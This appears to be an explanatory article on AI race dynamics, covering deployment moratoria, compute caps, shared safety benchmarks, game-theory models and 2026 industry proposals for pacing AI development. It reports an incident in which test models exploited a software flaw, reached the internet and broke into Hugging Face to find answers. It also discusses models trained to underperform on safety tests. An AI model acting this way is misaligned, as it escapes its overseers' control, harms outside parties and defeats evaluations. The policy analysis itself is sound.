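# Coordination instruments for AI races: deployment moratoria, compute caps and shared safety benchmarks

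## What an AI race is and what the three instruments change

An AI race is a competition in which each developer or state gains from being ahead and so cuts the time or money it spends on safety. The leading competitors are the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, with Chinese developers behind them. These developers compete to build frontier models, which are models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Governments also compete, mainly those of the United States and China, because each expects the leader to gain power.

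A coordination instrument is a rule or device that changes what competitors gain or lose by hurrying, without relying on their goodwill. One candidate for AI is a moratorium, an agreed or imposed temporary stop. Another is a compute cap, a limit on the computing power a developer may use. A third is a shared safety benchmark, a common test of a model's dangerous capabilities or safeguards, with the same pass mark for every developer. Coordination became a practical question in July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow down together. In September the leaders of four of those companies endorsed a slower pace.

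### Why a careful developer still hurries

Suppose a company has just finished training a model and suspects that three more months of testing would turn up a serious fault. If it ships now, it keeps its customers and investors. Every new capability can help justify the next funding round or stock-market listing, as Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026) pointed out. These gains go to the company, but if the fault is real, most of the damage falls on other people, such as whoever runs the server that the model breaks into.

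Waiting also improves safety less than it seems to, because the company's rivals have models of roughly the same strength, and its testing does not fix the faults in theirs. The careful developer therefore bears the full burden of delay while most of the risk to the world remains, and a developer that tests less may take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. Whether the AI race is exactly a prisoner's dilemma depends on the size of the gains and harms, which formal models of racing spell out.

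People inside the companies describe the pressure in much the same way. Many of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement, and some added personal comments, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied on the day it appeared. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries each have an interest in going as fast as they can, even if humanity would be better off with a slower pace. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thought competition was keeping all the laboratories' work on catastrophic risks to a minimum. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic said he had seen the pace put pressure on laboratories to cut corners, although he did not think the current speed was dangerous yet. These comments are good evidence that insiders feel the pressure, but they are impressions from people who chose to sign and do not measure how much testing anyone skipped.

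In an ordinary race to market, a phone maker with a three-month lead gets three months of extra sales. An AI developer may also be able to use its lead to extend that lead through recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. That would make the first-mover gain (the extra profit or power from getting there first) far larger and increase the temptation to skimp on safety.

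### One model from training to release

A frontier model begins as a training run, in which thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers over weeks or months. Engineers measure the size of the run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A compute cap limits that size, so a richer company can no longer buy a lead by making its run bigger. This weakens one motive for rushing to raise money and build data centres. A training moratorium goes further and stops the run altogether.

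The next stage is internal deployment, the developer's own use of the model before or without public release. Outsiders see little of this stage, and it matters more every year. By June 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios. If recursive self-improvement comes, it will happen at this stage. A moratorium can cover this stage by imposing a fixed waiting period after training, during which the developer may not use the new model to improve later ones. A rival who finishes training early then gains little from the head start until the period ends.

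Public release is the last stage, and a deployment moratorium can block it for everyone until an agreed date. A shared safety benchmark instead controls the step from one stage to the next. If it is placed before release, it becomes a release gate, and the developer may sell the model only after it passes. Developers then have to do safety work to reach the market, so a company that skips it finishes training sooner but cannot sell its model.

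In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something close to a release gate in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to a summary by the blogger ypyl (2026), *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts*, outside testers would have to check every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block an unsafe release. The set amount is a compute threshold, which people often confuse with a compute cap. The threshold determines which models the law covers but does not itself forbid anything.

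The instruments can also be combined. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were recent, links the test to the moratorium by making a dangerous result trigger the pause. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The sample is small, though, and agreeing with a survey statement doesn't commit respondents to anything.

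What a gate can prevent depends on where it stands. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a set of hacking problems. The models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently because they had worked out that the answers might be stored there. A gate at public release would not have stopped this, because it happened inside OpenAI's own testing. Commenting on the July statement, Brandon Houghton of OpenAI argued more generally that rules covering only public models may push the strongest ones into private use, and so "slow access without slowing the frontier."

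### Changing incentives, and the July statement

A coordination instrument tries to slow an AI race by changing developers' incentives, whereas persuading developers to be careful changes their intentions. A measure that changes incentives still works on a developer whose leader does not care about safety, or whose careful leader has been fired.

The July statement is useful here because its signatories already have the intention. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or state from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the frontier as a whole. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Pacing means slowing capability progress, without stopping it, so that safety work keeps up. The signatories did not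 request a pause. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described the request as one for tools to slow down "if it ever becomes necessary".

An earlier open letter on superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute and reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, called for a moratorium with exit conditions. Its signatories wanted development prohibited outright until there is broad scientific consensus that it can proceed safely and strong public support for it. The July statement calls only for someone to build the means of slowing or stopping development.

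The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the statement, as did Amodei and several of his co-founders. Simon Willison later gave the total number of signatories as 1,324. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count from the first evening that used staff numbers from LinkedIn. By that count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The statement is therefore strong evidence about the views of people at the top of these companies, but fairly weak evidence about everyone else's. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

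The signatories disagreed about what the tools should be. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form they should take or whether automated AI research was the right target. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, by contrast, could imagine an urgent need for an indefinite ban. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the laboratories to begin designing mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

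Some of the comments amount to objections to particular instruments. Dawn Song of Meta warned against "arbitrary thresholds that fail to capture true risk", which is a problem for any limit based only on FLOP. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that many slowdown proposals concentrate control of AI in a few hands.

The text's vague wording attracted both signatures and criticism. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained, in remarks that thezvi quotes, that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. thezvi replied that the soft wording let people sign who want the option to slow down but don't think it is time to do so yet. Both points seem right to me, since a text that Sawyer and Carroll can both sign cannot settle much about what to build.

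Talk of incentives faces a more awkward objection. In April, Grace (2026) observed in *An easy coordination problem?* that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei are among the people who warn of the race's dangers while supposedly being trapped in it. If four people with that much power are afraid of the same thing, why can't they simply agree to stop?

### Amodei's three steps

Five months later the four moved partway. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents would attempt. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a stronger group could take over much of the internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers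 much about how AI goes wrong. Current models are strong enough, and he thought an extra year or two of study before the critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. The first is for each frontier company to give independent assessors lasting access like an employee's, so they can check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to. He calls them embedded evaluators and cites the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, some of which would need government help to be legal. The third is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

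Embedded evaluators let one party verify that another is keeping to an agreement, but they do not slow anyone down by themselves. Without verification, a company has little reason to believe a rival's promise. The coordination instruments themselves appear mostly in the third step, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) orders by difficulty. Amodei thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the easiest to get. He thinks tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. Such tests are effectively a shared safety benchmark. He expects a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement to be the hardest, and compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent.

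The first reactions came within hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also promised embedded evaluators at OpenAI. Amodei wanted waivers from antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors, but Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin (The Indian Express, *Should frontier AI development slow down?*).

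That answers only about half of Grace's question. The four could agree in a day that a slower pace was desirable, but Berkowitz noted that they still had to show they meant the same thing by "slow". None of them can bind investors or Chinese competitors either. Amodei acknowledges that companies in democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

Others doubted the motives behind the proposal. David Sacks, who was the White House adviser on AI until March, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that a company shapes to its own advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but added that Anthropic is currently winning it. He concluded that regulation should set the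 incentives and that the companies should not police themselves. The lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws had been less suspicious. On 4 September, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they had already called on the laboratories to coordinate on pacing.

Amodei's plan also has critics who think it is too timid. In a second essay on 30 November, which added five principles for legislation, Amodei called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with Beijing.

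### The case for not slowing down

President Trump rejected the plan within a day of the September essay. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and that "very negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen. His dismissal of the dangers is hard to reconcile with July, when AI agents broke into an outside company, though the damage was small. But if a lead in AI does bring lasting power, a country that slows down alone takes a real risk. Amodei accepts this too, and he wants restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment that reach China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. In Beijing, the same position looks like an attempt to keep China down. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan a way to preserve American hegemony, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest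 Test*.

Delay also harms people. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right, a slowdown of a year or two would lead to a great many deaths that earlier cures would have prevented. Whether a slowdown is still justified depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and he and Trump disagree widely about that.

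Monopoly is another concern, because a race among several firms at least keeps any one of them from owning the technology. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, supported deliberate pacing but insisted that a handful of companies must not control AI. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* quotes a post in which the investor Michael Burry argued more bluntly that slowing down helps whoever is ahead, just when "competition is coming up fast".

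Burry's complaint applies to some instruments more than others. A compute cap first limits the companies with the most chips, so it should help those behind them catch up. A safety test that costs the same for everyone burdens a small company more than a large one. A moratorium on release protects products already on sale.

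## How payoffs produce a race, and how each instrument alters them

Two laboratories, A and B, are each about to finish a model of the same strength. Each can be careful or careless, and being careless is quicker. If they release at the same time, each earns 7. If one releases first, it earns 10 and the other earns 4. Every careless release carries some chance of an accident, which lowers each laboratory's expected earnings by 2 (the damage multiplied by its probability), whichever of them was careless. The numbers are invented, and the unit could be billions of dollars.

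Suppose B is careful. If A is careful too, they release together and A earns 7. If A is careless, it releases first, earns 10 and loses 2 to the risk it has created, which leaves 8. Suppose instead that B is careless. If A is careful, it releases second, earns 4 and loses 2 to the risk B has created, which leaves 2. If A is careless too, they again release together and A earns 7, but it loses 4 to the risk from both releases, which leaves 3.

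| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| **A is careless** | A gets 8, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

A does better by being careless whatever B does. If B is careful, A gets 8 by being careless rather than 7, and if B is careless, A gets 3 rather than 2. B faces the same payoffs, so both are careless and get 3 each, when they could have had 7 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful doesn't help, because each laboratory gains 1 by breaking it whether or not the other keeps its own.

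### Changing one number at a time

Haste raises a laboratory's payoff by 3, from 7 to 10 or from 4 to 7, but also brings that laboratory 2 in expected harm. The gain exceeds the harm, and each coordination instrument is meant to reverse that inequality.

A deployment moratorium sets a common earliest release date. If the date is late enough for a careful laboratory to be ready, both laboratories release on the same day whether or not they took care, and the payoffs of 10 and 4 no longer apply. Against a careful rival, care now earns 7 and carelessness 5. Against a careless rival, care earns 5 and carelessness 3. Carelessness no longer leads to an earlier release, but it still carries its risk. If the date is too early, only the careless laboratory is ready by then, and the original payoffs apply again.

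A compute cap makes being first worth less and being second less harmful, because the laboratory that releases first can't turn its early revenue into a vastly bigger training run. Suppose the cap changes the payoffs for first and second place from 10 and 4 to 8 and 6. Against a careful rival, carelessness then earns 6 and care earns 7. Against a careless rival, carelessness earns 3 and care earns 4, so care is the better choice either way. A weaker cap might achieve nothing. If it narrowed the payoffs only to 9.5 and 4.5, carelessness would still win, by 7.5 to 7 against a careful rival and by 3 to 2.5 against a careless one. In this game, the laboratories don't become gradually more careful as the cap tightens, but switch to care all at once when the gain from haste drops below 2.

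A release gate keeps the 10 and the 4 but makes the quick route uncertain. A careless laboratory that fails the test has to go back and do the work it skipped, so it finishes behind its careful rival and gets 4 instead of the 8 it hoped for. How well the gate works depends on how often the test passes careless models and fails careful ones.

Even with no instrument, care is the better choice once the expected harm to each laboratory exceeds 3. At a harm of 4, carelessness earns 6 against a careful rival and −1 against a careless one, while care earns 7 and 0. Grace asked why four frightened executives can't simply stop. In this game they would, each for selfish reasons, if the accident they fear would do enough harm to their own companies. Only harm to the laboratories counts, so the payoffs in the table would stay the same even if a careless release also did 50 in harm to the rest of the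 world.

### When each would slow down if the other did

In the game above, a laboratory gains as much by being first as it loses by being second, but the two amounts can differ. Suppose being first is worth 9, being second is worth 3, and each careless release lowers both laboratories' payoffs by 3. If its rival is careful, a laboratory gets 7 by being careful and 6 by being careless. If its rival is careless, it gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being careless. Each laboratory therefore does best by copying the other.

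Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It has two Nash equilibria, meaning sets of choices from which nobody gains by changing alone. Both laboratories are careful and get 7 in one equilibrium, and both are careless and get 1 in the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to be careless.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would cheat even if it were certain that the other was complying, so an agreement must change the payoffs. Good verification may be enough in a stag hunt, because each side wants to comply as long as it trusts the other to. Amodei's embedded evaluators would therefore accomplish a lot in a stag hunt but little in a prisoner's dilemma.

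### Teams, enmity and knowledge

The two-laboratory game allows only one degree of carelessness and assumes that both sides are equally skilled. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) relaxed both assumptions and became the starting point for much later work. In its model, any number of teams, n, race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the winner's safety level. If it doesn't work, there is a disaster, which every team values at 0.

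A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting, so when μ is large, cutting corners gains a team very little.

If a team that knows nobody's capability, not even its own, cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The team keeps cutting until the gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or chooses complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. More rivals and more enmity both lower the safety level.

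Armstrong and his co-authors worked out two further cases, one where each team knows its own capability and one where everybody knows everybody's. Setting μ to 2 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
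| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Reducing enmity lowers the risk of disaster in every case, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing so by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Adding teams nearly always raises the risk, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. At μ = 10 and full enmity, the chance of disaster then falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

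When all capabilities are public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by e, the degree of enmity between teams. This is the highest safety level that gives the runner-up no reason to undercut it. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that learn they are almost level take almost no precautions.

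*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that whether secrecy improves safety depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Rivals who learn about each other may discover that they are close and cut safety, or that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut it. On balance, the paper found public knowledge less risky than private knowledge, except in highly decisive races. The 2013 model is as decisive as a race can be, since the top score always wins. It is unclear whether real AI development is that decisive. Several companies have sold very similar models for years without any of them winning outright, although recursive self-improvement could change this.

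### A compute cap also changes who is ahead

If a comfortable lead lets the leader take precautions, then a cap that helps laggards catch up has two opposite effects on safety. It shrinks the prize for winning, which should weaken the incentive to race, but it also removes the lead that made precautions possible. Laggards may be the more dangerous party, however. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a race game chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and that players' choices followed their rival's earlier ones. This is evidence from real people, but a short game is very different from running a company. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models competition between hostile states and also finds that the state tempted to gamble is a capable laggard close behind the leader,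 and that the shared risk falls if it catches up.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models computing power directly. In the model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and a disaster harms all of them. Safety can also become harder to achieve as performance rises, since a more powerful system may need more work to make it safe.

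For identical developers, more expensive computing power improves safety only when performance grows faster than safety as the developers spend more. In one example, performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. A price rise then improves safety if a 1% gain in performance reduces safety by more than 1%. If the reduction is smaller, a price rise makes safety worse, because developers use less computing power for safety work that would have more than offset the effect of higher performance.

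Jensen and colleagues studied prices, not caps, but a developer under a cap also has to ration its computing power, and it might do so by using less for safety. A cap on training runs that leaves safety testing uncapped would avoid part of this problem. They also found that a huge subsidy to one developer makes the race very safe, since nobody else can compete and the winner doesn't have to rush, whereas a modest subsidy often makes the race less safe. They observed these patterns by solving the model for many sets of numbers, but did not prove them.

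Jensen's plain summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, gives only lukewarm support to price changes as a policy and suggests that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better. Such a discount resembles a release gate because it rewards the precaution itself, rather than raising the price of all compute and hoping that developers cut back in the right place.

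### Fudenberg and Koh's two firms

In most of these models, developers choose once, but real developers can watch each other and change their minds. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asking when two profit-seeking firms would slow to a safe pace without government involvement.

At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. The capability frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and in society's readiness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. At g = 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as the capability of a firm at full speed.

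There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, which can grow with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause above the threshold does not eliminate the hazard, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. If both advance equally, both profits grow at α − β.

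The simplest case has a constant hazard of disaster, λ, everywhere above the threshold. Both firms start level, exactly on the threshold. If they pace, both move at speed g, they face no hazard, and profits grow at g(α − β). If they race, profits grow at the full α − β, but they face the hazard. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth, so joint pacing is worth more to the firms than joint racing when λ is greater than this gain. With g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster a year if the rates are yearly.

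This shows what the two firms would choose if they could decide together. Whether either would stick to that choice when deciding alone depends on two cutoffs. The lower one is again (1 − g)(α − β). Below it, a firm that races is sure of at least the joint-racing payoff, which is higher than the payoff from pacing, so permanent pacing cannot be sustained. The upper cutoff is (1 − g)α, which is 0.15 when α = 0.3 and β = 0.2.

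The upper cutoff is higher because a firm gives up more by slowing alone than by slowing together with its rival. A firm that slows while its rival races gives up its own growth, α. When both slow, each also avoids the damage from the other's progress, β, so its net loss is only α − β. Fudenberg and Koh show that the same two cutoffs apply when the hazard grows with distance, once that hazard is converted into an equivalent constant rate.

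Below 0.05, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. The firms would choose to race even if they decided jointly, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. The public might not choose the race, because the firms' estimate of the hazard counts only their lost profits. Racing is sometimes better for the public too. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) describes a model in which fast, unsafe development is better for everyone when the risk is low compared with the speed gained, and in which very effective punishment leads to over-regulation.

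**Between 0.05 and 0.15, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt.** In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down beside a rival that always races. Slowing until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 to the firm (relative to its starting profit). Racing at once is worth slightly more, 0.3448, so the firm races. If the rival were willing to pace after catching up, the same slowdown would lead to lasting safety.

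Above 0.15, pacing is still an equilibrium but permanent racing no longer is, because the danger is great enough that a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Similarly, at high enough danger, the laboratories in the two-laboratory game chose care without any instrument.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, to 0.02 and 0.06 at g = 0.8, so a smaller hazard is enough to support pacing. But if capability is already far above the threshold when the firms begin, they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so they keep racing. An agreement may therefore fail even if it would have held earlier.

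### Why hidden models make pacing harder

Pacing survives in the middle region because each firm can see what the other is doing and respond. If each firm had to choose one speed permanently, they would face a prisoner's dilemma. With the rates above, a hazard of 0.1 and a discount rate of 0.2 (the rate at which firms mark down future profits), joint pacing in the model is worth about 6.7 years of current profit to each firm, and joint racing is worth 5. A firm that raced against a committed pacer would get 10 and leave the pacer with 2.9. If the pacer can respond by racing too, the first firm can no longer get 10, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

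Secrecy restores some of that 10. Suppose rivals can see a firm's internal model only when the firm deploys it, after a lag L. The firm can then race unseen for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps even if its rival starts racing the moment it finds out. In the middle region, pacing therefore holds only if the lag is short enough. With the rates above and a hazard of 0.1, pacing holds for lags of up to about four years. With a hazard of 0.06, just over the lower cutoff, the limit is only about eight months. The rates are made up, so the durations mean little, but the drop between them shows that even modest secrecy can prevent pacing where the case for it is weak. Below the lower cutoff no lag is short enough, and above the upper cutoff pacing can survive any lag.

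Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They mention that firms could do this through an embedded evaluator such as METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Evaluators would then shorten the time in which a firm can gain from cheating, which is a more exact job than checking that it keeps its safety promises.

It also seems to contradict the finding that knowledge makes races more dangerous. The teams in the 2013 model move once, so they can use knowledge of a rival only to decide how much safety to cut. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use it to detect cheating and respond. An agreement meant to last for years seems closer to Fudenberg and Koh's later model, so I would give that model more weight here.

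### When better safety technology feeds the race

In the two-laboratory game, if each careless release causes a harm of 4, both laboratories are careful and each earns 7. A technique that halves the harm to 2 makes the world more dangerous, because carelessness again becomes the better choice for each laboratory. Both are then careless, and each suffers an expected harm of 4, where before it suffered none. A technique that cut the harm to 0.5 would still leave both careless, but each would suffer an expected harm of only 1.

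People take more risk when an activity gets safer, which economists call risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues found that this can weaken or reverse the benefit of safer technology, provided competitors are not already deploying the riskiest versions. In a related model by Robert Trager and four co-authors, the safety-performance tradeoff model, each level of performance carries a level of risk. A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at every level, and firms respond by moving up to a level they previously considered too dangerous. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduced an interactive version and described how competition can wipe out the whole benefit of a breakthrough.

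According to Modeling Cooperation, an actual rise in total risk depends on restrictive assumptions and is highly unlikely in practice. Firms usually offset only part of the safety benefit by taking more risk, as drivers do with seat belts. The toy example above shows that a rise is possible, but not how common it is.

In this model, safety work always helps if firms already operate at a performance boundary, where going further is prohibitively costly, because they can't convert extra safety into extra speed. The model's boundary comes from the technology, but a binding compute cap would create a similar one by law. This is an argument for combining a cap with safety research.

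### What the models leave out

Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that both firms know the hazard exactly, but in practice nobody does. With the rates used above, a firm that puts the hazard at 3% a year would see no reason to slow down, while one that puts it at 20% would slow down even if its rival never did. Jensen and colleagues let developers disagree about how hard safety is, but still assume that each knows exactly what the other believes.

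The model also fixes the speed of safety research. In reality, a company that slows down can move researchers and computing power to safety work, which would raise g and make pacing more attractive than it is in the model. But the model leaves out recursive self-improvement, because its top speed never changes. A lead that kept growing by itself would be worth much more than L(1 − g), and a few months of secrecy would do more damage.

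Most of the models also fix the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies market structure and finds a critical market size above which firms race to build AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work) even though reaching it has negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom when AGI arrives depends on whether the market is above or below that size. The effect of a compute cap is therefore hard to predict from a two-player game. None of the games above includes a newcomer who never signed the agreement.

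Competition can also cause delay. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci describe firms that hold back so they can learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost. They also find that premature deployment is more likely when firms' technologies are similar, as the leading models are.

Researchers have barely begun to measure these pressures. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to estimate their size in a calibrated period of rapid AI progress. Its model separates three sources of haste: impatience, the harm a developer does to others, and the contest itself. Moratoria and caps act mainly on the contest, so a laboratory that is impatient or doesn't bear the cost of its accidents would still have reasons to hurry under either.

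The two-laboratory game is also unrealistic in a way that matters when drafting the rule. Its common release date works perfectly because the players cannot break it. A real laboratory can finish its model early, leave it unreleased as the rule requires, and use it to develop the next one.

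## How a moratorium on training or release works

A moratorium has to specify which activities stop, what triggers it, how long it lasts and what ends it. The choice of activities matters because laboratories that share a release date can still race in private. In June 2026, Anthropic asked for a way to pause development if AI began improving itself faster than society could cope. According to Dawn, it said a meaningful pause would need agreement among several well-funded laboratories and rules on what triggers it, what lifts it and who oversees it.

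### What stops

A ban on release is the easiest kind of moratorium to check, because anyone can see whether a product is on sale. But internal research continues, so when the ban ends, a company may release something two generations ahead of its last model that outsiders tested.

A ban on training prevents the next model from being built, provided the drafters can define training. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) allows for a narrow version, in which a company stops only its frontier training runs, and a broad version, in which it also stops small experiments aimed at making models more capable. Under the narrow version, researchers can spend the pause finding better algorithms on small models, which will make the first large run afterwards more powerful. The broad version requires inspectors to check many small jobs.

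A ban on using new models for AI research most directly addresses the danger of recursive self-improvement, but outsiders can see very little of that use. Auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out. For example, an engineer who asks a model to speed up data processing could be working on a customer's product or on the next Claude.

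The simplest proposal from AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, avoids this problem by tracking the chips. During a temporary pause, each company would have to spend all its computing power on serving outside customers. It could still earn money, but it would have no computing power left for training, and its internal models would stop advancing.

### What starts it

Starting a moratorium on a set date is clear, but the date is unrelated to danger, and every developer has a reason to rush its current training run through beforehand. Starting it when a model fails a safety test ties it to danger but gives developers a reason not to test thoroughly. A company might even train its model to underperform on the test. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks and checking whether hidden ability appears.

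An incident is harder to dispute than a test score, but a moratorium triggered by one starts only after the harm has happened. The Hugging Face break-in did little damage, but the next incident may do more. A moratorium could instead begin once enough developers have joined. That protects early signatories from stopping alone, but each developer can wait for the others to join, and the last one needed can veto the moratorium.

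A moratorium can also start too early. AI Futures Project argues that extra time is most useful late in an acceleration of AI progress, when the risks are higher and models are capable enough to help with safety research. A long pause before then could use up political patience that would have been more useful later.

### From a failed test to resumption

*Coordinated Pausing*, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023, works out the version with a failed test as its trigger. Suppose laboratory A tests a new model and finds that it can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus. The proposal then runs as follows:

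1. A's model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities.
2. A pauses certain research and development activities.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work of their own.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put adequate precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

The process repeats each time a model fails. The third step, in which A's rivals also pause, makes the moratorium a coordination instrument. If A had to pause alone, it could lose its lead by testing honestly, so it would have a motive to test badly. When its rivals pause too, A loses much less by finding the fault. But laboratory B then has to stop because of A's discovery and will be tempted to argue that its own work isn't "related", although a laboratory that is far behind might welcome the leader's failure.

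Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in who makes the developers pause:

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | The public has to hear about the failed test |
| Agreement among developers | Their promises to one another | Each still gains by cheating, and antitrust law may forbid the deal |
| Shared auditor | One auditor tests every member's models, and all pause if any fails | The auditor needs the members' cooperation to see their models |
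| Legal requirement | The state | Foreign developers fall outside the law |

A shared auditor shortens the time a developer can race undetected, so it should help most in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, only the legal version reliably makes developers worse off if they cheat. All four versions need evaluations that catch dangerous models.

### Anthropic's 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90

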